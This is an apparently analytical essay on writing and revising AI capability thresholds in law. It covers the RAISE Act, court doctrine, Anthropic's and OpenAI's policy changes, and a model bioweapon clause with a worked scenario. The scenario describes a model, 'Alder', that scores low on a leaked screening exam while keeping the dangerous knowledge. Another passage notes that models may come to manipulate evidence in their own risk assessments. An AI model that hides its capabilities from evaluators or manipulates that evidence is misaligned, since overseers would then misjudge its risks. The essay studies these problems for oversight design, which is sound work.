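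New York rewrote its RAISE Act before it took effect. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the whole article. From 2028, an office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report with any recommended updates. The office can also adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But an agency can't normally use such rules to override a figure in a statute, so changing the 10^26 threshold would probably take a new law.

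Companies can change their own thresholds much more easily. In both states, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but neither law sets a standard for the justification. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty, which can reach $3 million for a repeat violation. A developer that expects to miss one of its own requirements therefore has a reason to delete it beforehand.

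New York's law has one self-correcting provision worth copying. The office may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, and must withdraw that acceptance once the federal rule no longer is. A drafter could similarly allow a safety test to be used only while it still predicts the criterion.

If a federal law set one threshold and barred states from choosing another, an outdated threshold would apply everywhere until Congress changed it. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and strongly supports this proposal in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

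### What American courts allow

Leaving the details to an agency has become legally riskier. For forty years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. A federal regulator with a vague power to restrict "dangerous" models could spend years defending its definition in court and then lose.

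The decision still allows lawmakers to explicitly delegate a question to an agency. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its power and gave adequate reasons. A statute should therefore expressly authorise the regulator to define the construct and the panel to choose the tests.

Old federal rules have also become easier to challenge in court. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a company generally has six years to sue from the time a rule first harms it, however old the rule is. A new AI company could therefore challenge a threshold that its older rivals had long accepted.

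Expert panels raise a different problem, because the Constitution limits who can make binding federal decisions. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a panel of outside experts whose recommendations determine what health insurers must cover. It relied on the health secretary's power to remove the members and block their recommendations. The regulator's veto in the layered design serves the same purpose. But the regulator could also veto a test that is sound but inconvenient, so lawmakers should at least require it to publish its reasons. State courts have their own doctrines on deference and delegation.

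### Clauses that protect a threshold

A scheduled review makes someone re-examine a rule that people have got used to. The right interval depends on the measure. A yearly review may be enough for a compute threshold, but a cyber test can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a year. There also needs to be a consequence for missing the review date. When Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late, it also announced that it was doubling the interval between tests. A statute could instead make a default apply if a review is more than 90 days late, although this would penalize developers for a regulator's delay.

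The default matters most when a test saturates or turns out to be invalid. Developers gain by discrediting tests if the duty then lapses, and by defending bad tests if every model then counts as dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to require safeguards until a working test is available, but not to halt development solely because there isn't one. Some harmless models will have unnecessary filters, which gives their developers a reason to help pay for a better test.

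Before replacing a test, the panel should normally run a bridging study to match scores on the old and new tests. This is expensive, and it won't work if the panel waits until every leading model scores 98% on the old test, because the scores then no longer show which model is more capable. The panel should start developing a successor while the best models still score around 70%. If the old test measured the wrong thing, the panel instead has to check the new test against the criterion, for example by comparing its scores with the results of laboratory trials.

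Loosening a rule should take longer than tightening it. A regulator that discovers a new danger may have to act within days, but it can usually publish its reasons and give 60 days' notice before loosening a rule. The slower process means that a rule that is too strict will stay that way for longer, and a regulator may also hesitate to tighten a rule if it expects trouble loosening it again. To limit both problems, emergency changes could lapse after six months unless the regulator confirms them through the normal process.

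Transition rules determine what happens to models that are already on sale. If a new threshold never applies to them, companies will hurry to release models before it takes effect. If it applies immediately, customers can lose a service they depend on. For a model that runs on the company's servers, a drafter might allow 30 days to add safeguards and a longer period before any withdrawal. Nobody can recall published weights, so a rule can at most require the developer to stop distributing them and report what it knows about their use.

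An expiry date stops a poor measure from staying in force through neglect, but it can also reward those who benefit from delay. The EU dealt with this by granting the Commission a five-year power to amend the threshold, starting in August 2024, which renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. When a test expires, the default should take effect and the duty should remain.

Each of these clauses makes the rule harder to predict, and a company may plan a training run many months before it knows which test will apply. The panel can reduce this uncertainty by making routine changes on two fixed dates a year and using the version in force when testing begins.

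### Testing the method on real revisions

Anthropic's policy is a useful test case, because Anthropic has revised it eight times since 2023 and published a log of the changes. Six of them are especially relevant:

| Date | Change | Part of the rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and adapt without help prompts more testing, not automatic safeguards | Consequence | The ability, at the level first considered, did not need stronger safeguards |
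| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Test method | The shorter interval led to rushed work |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Consequence | Weapons risk comes mostly from many users getting past filters, not from theft |
| February 2026 | The implied promise to pause goes, and stricter measures become recommendations | Consequence | A company that stopped alone would leave the pace to less careful rivals |
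| May 2026 | New wording for novel biological and chemical weapons | Construct | It follows the feared route to harm more closely |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing AI progress does not count as a crossing | Construct | Such progress may not go on to accelerate |

Only the change to the testing interval belongs in a schedule, where measurement experts could reasonably decide it. The two rewordings would need a regulator and public comment. The other three changed what Anthropic had to do, and under a layered law, lawmakers would have had to approve them.

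The February rewrite is the most disputed. Anthropic had a reason for it besides the problem of less careful rivals. As GovAI explains, the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version broadened this to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding, although Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

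GovAI's reviewers worried that without the promise, Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act. Admitting in a report that the risk is too high won't have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. They also note that some people trust Anthropic less because it never corrected the impression that the promise was firm. They still came to view the update more favourably, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

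Anthropic's argument about rivals is a good reason for a law, because a statute that binds every developer removes most of the disadvantage of stopping alone. Anthropic thinks outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. In the meantime, it can still stop voluntarily. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Because the pause was voluntary, no rule determines when it should end.

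The rewrite also replaced fixed safety levels with risk reports in which the developer argues its case. Anthropic had found lists of required controls "overly rigid", so it now sets out what a developer would have to argue and how strong the argument must be. This makes the policy durable, because it contains few details that can go out of date, but it also leaves outsiders with little to check. Anthropic concedes in the February version that companies may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

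The new policy also dropped its references to cyber operations, without giving a reason. Cyber had never been a formal threshold, only a capability under "active assessment". GovAI suggests that Anthropic may no longer have thought cyberattacks likely to be catastrophic. Within two months, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's entire simulated network. If Anthropic had been required to publish its reasons, readers could have compared them with that result.

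The May rewording is harder to judge because its two changes probably have opposite effects. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team, such as one with moderate resources and expert support, to cause far more damage than COVID-19. The new one covers models that could replace one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. It also lowers the level of harm to something comparable to COVID-19. The change in harm brings in more models, while the change from helping a team to replacing an expert probably excludes some. Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether the threshold became stricter overall. Anthropic could find out by applying both versions to the same models, and publish the results.

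OpenAI has a clause, written in advance, that lets it relax safeguards when a rival doesn't match them. The reasoning is that one company's restrictions prevent less harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Publishing the conditions is better than changing the safeguards quietly, but OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, at a time when a rival has gained a commercial advantage. GovAI warns that Anthropic's old exception would have encouraged the company to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't, and OpenAI's clause creates the same incentive. Under a layered law, the regulator would decide whether to relax the rule, and would act against the rival first.

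### Science or pressure?

It is often hard to tell whether a company changed a threshold because of new evidence or because the old one had become inconvenient. A scientific revision should cite evidence that existed before anyone needed the change, and the company should apply the same reasoning when it leads to a stricter rule. A change made just before a model would have crossed the old threshold deserves more suspicion than one made a year earlier.

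The May 2025 change to ASL-3 security is a borderline case. The reason is plausible, because a thief who steals a model is only one person, while a method of getting past the filters can spread to thousands. But Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month it first applied it, to Claude Opus 4, and cited no new evidence in the log.

A single change to a rule usually isn't enough to show whether science or pressure drove it. Suppose revisions based on science loosen a rule half the time, while revisions made under pressure loosen it 90% of the time. One loosening then multiplies the odds that pressure was the cause by 1.8, and five in a row multiply them by about 19 (1.8^5). These rates are invented, and the calculation treats one company's revisions as independent of each other, which they aren't, but the example shows why a complete record of changes is more useful than an argument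 about one of them.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It added a threshold for automated research in 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in 2025. Since February 2026, however, it has mostly added provisions on reports and outside review, and mostly removed duties to stop or to secure its models. We would expect this pattern if competition had made restrictions more expensive. The pattern also fits Anthropic's published explanation, which therefore helped outsiders understand the change.

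Anthropic's record-keeping has some good features. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including changes to the research and biological thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original text of old goals. One of these, set in February, was to find ways around Anthropic's own safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do, and Anthropic met it in October, almost three months early. A threshold log should also preserve old wording, and it should list every model, past or awaiting release, whose classification would change under the new wording. If only the model awaiting release is affected, the threshold may have been changed to suit it.

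### Who measures, who decides and who revises

One group should measure a model, a second should decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and a third should revise the rule. Testers who also decide may score borderline answers to get the result they want. Officials who both decide and revise can avoid a difficult decision by redefining the threshold. People who built a test and also control revisions may keep it in use after it has stopped working.

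Anthropic only partly separates these jobs. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on risk assessments and also propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must also approve a risk report when a decision to proceed depends heavily on comparisons with rivals. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

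Another check weakened in July. The February policy relied partly on employees to object if the public version of a risk report hid something important, and all staff with regular clearance could read the full version. Anthropic now has to share the full version with at least 200 employees. It says some information has become too sensitive for wider circulation, which is reasonable for a growing company, but fewer people can now object.

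AI can help write its own assessment, a complication that drug and air regulators never had. The August risk report includes Claude's review of one of the report's risk assessments. Anthropic warned in its share-offering filing, quoted by Zinner, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's research. The company accepts in its policy that models may eventually do much of the work behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. Another developer's model could check some of that work, but models trained in similar ways may share blind spots.

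Audits help most with the decision. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 can show whether a company tested what it promised to test and applied the wording in force at the time. Anthropic plans a similar yearly review of its main procedures, but that review does not cover whether the outcomes were sound. Evaluators who work inside a company, as Amodei recommends and Anthropic has begun to allow, might also notice if staff propose a new definition just after an awkward result.

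A regulator that can run its own tests, as the European Commission can, doesn't have to rely on a company's measurements. It can use secret tasks and put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities. It can also test only a sample of models. If it retests one in four at random, a developer that understates the abilities of five models in a row has a 76% chance of having at least one of them retested (1 − 0.75^5). New York's law already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the state's AI office. A similar levy could pay for tests without letting developers choose the testers.

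### A model clause

A threshold for biological weapons could look like this, with numbers that are only placeholders:

> **In the statute**
>
> 1. The purpose of this rule is to stop AI models from contributing materially to a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.
> 2. If a model reaches the threshold, its developer must filter dangerous requests, protect the model against theft, and give unfiltered access only to vetted users.
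> 3. If the schedule contains no valid screening exam, every frontier model must have the filters and protection against theft until a trial shows that it is below the threshold.
> 4. The regulator may define the threshold. An independent panel chooses the tests, and the regulator may veto its choice within 30 days by publishing reasons.
>
> **In the regulation**
>
> 5. A model reaches the threshold if it would at least double the chance that a person with a science degree but no laboratory training completes the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon, compared with using the internet without AI.
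>
> **In the schedule**
>
> 6. A model that scores 60% or more on the screening exam must undergo a trial, run by a laboratory that the regulator selects.
> 7. In the trial, 80 novices use the unfiltered model and 80 use only the internet. They attempt harmless tasks that about a quarter of people complete unaided. The model is below the threshold only if the trial rules out a doubling with 95% confidence (one-sided). The analysis must combine the results of all trials of the same model.
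> 8. The panel must suspend a test within 14 days of receiving credible evidence that it has leaked or no longer predicts trial results. Developers of models cleared by that test alone then have 30 days to comply with paragraph 3.
> 9. A new exam must predict the results of past trials. A change that would clear more models takes effect 60 days after the panel publishes its reasons and the results for past models under the old and new versions.
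> 10. The schedule expires after two years. Paragraph 3 then applies until the panel renews it.

About one in five models that give novices no help would fail the trial in paragraph 7 by chance. A developer can pay for more participants, but it can't repeat small trials until one goes well, because the results of all its trials are counted together.

The panel also can't correct a mistake in paragraph 5. If the main danger turned out to be AI help for trained biologists, even a perfect trial with novices wouldn't detect it, and the regulator would have to change the definition.

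### When the exam fails

Suppose three models are on the market when a flaw is found in the screening exam. On 1 March, a university laboratory writes new questions to the exam's specification and gives them to a model called Alder, which scores 72% after scoring 45% on the official exam. The official questions had leaked into its developer's safety training, which taught Alder to get them wrong without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. The panel suspends the exam on 15 March.

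| Model | Exam score | Largest gain the trial could not rule out | Before 15 March | After 15 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 45% | No trial | Unrestricted | Filters and protection against theft by 14 April |
| Birch | 70% | 1.8-fold | Unrestricted | No change |
| Cedar | 80% | 2.6-fold | Filters, protection against theft and vetted access | No change |

Alder's developer argues that with the exam discredited, nobody has shown its model to be dangerous. That is true, but paragraph 3 still requires safeguards for the model. Cedar's developer asks the regulator to lift Cedar's restrictions because the exam was unreliable. The regulator refuses because they are based on the trial.

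The panel then writes a new exam and keeps its questions secret. To set the pass mark, it gives the exam to eight models that have already been through trials. It can't compare scores with the old exam, since Alder's score there was wrong. Eight models are too few to locate the right pass mark precisely, so the panel sets it cautiously at 50%, which will send more models to trials than before.

Alder's own trial ends in August. The tasks are completed by 20 of the 80 people using only the internet and 24 of the 80 using Alder. The estimated gain is 1.2-fold and the upper limit is about 1.8, so Alder is below the threshold and its developer removes the filters on 1 September. If 27 people using Alder had completed the tasks, the upper limit would have been just over 2, and the developer would have had to keep the filters and restrict unfiltered access to vetted users.

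Alder's customers put up with nearly five months of filters that turned out to be unnecessary. If lawmakers had written the exam and its pass mark into the statute, Alder would have kept its legal clearance until they amended the law, even if the trial had shown it was dangerous.
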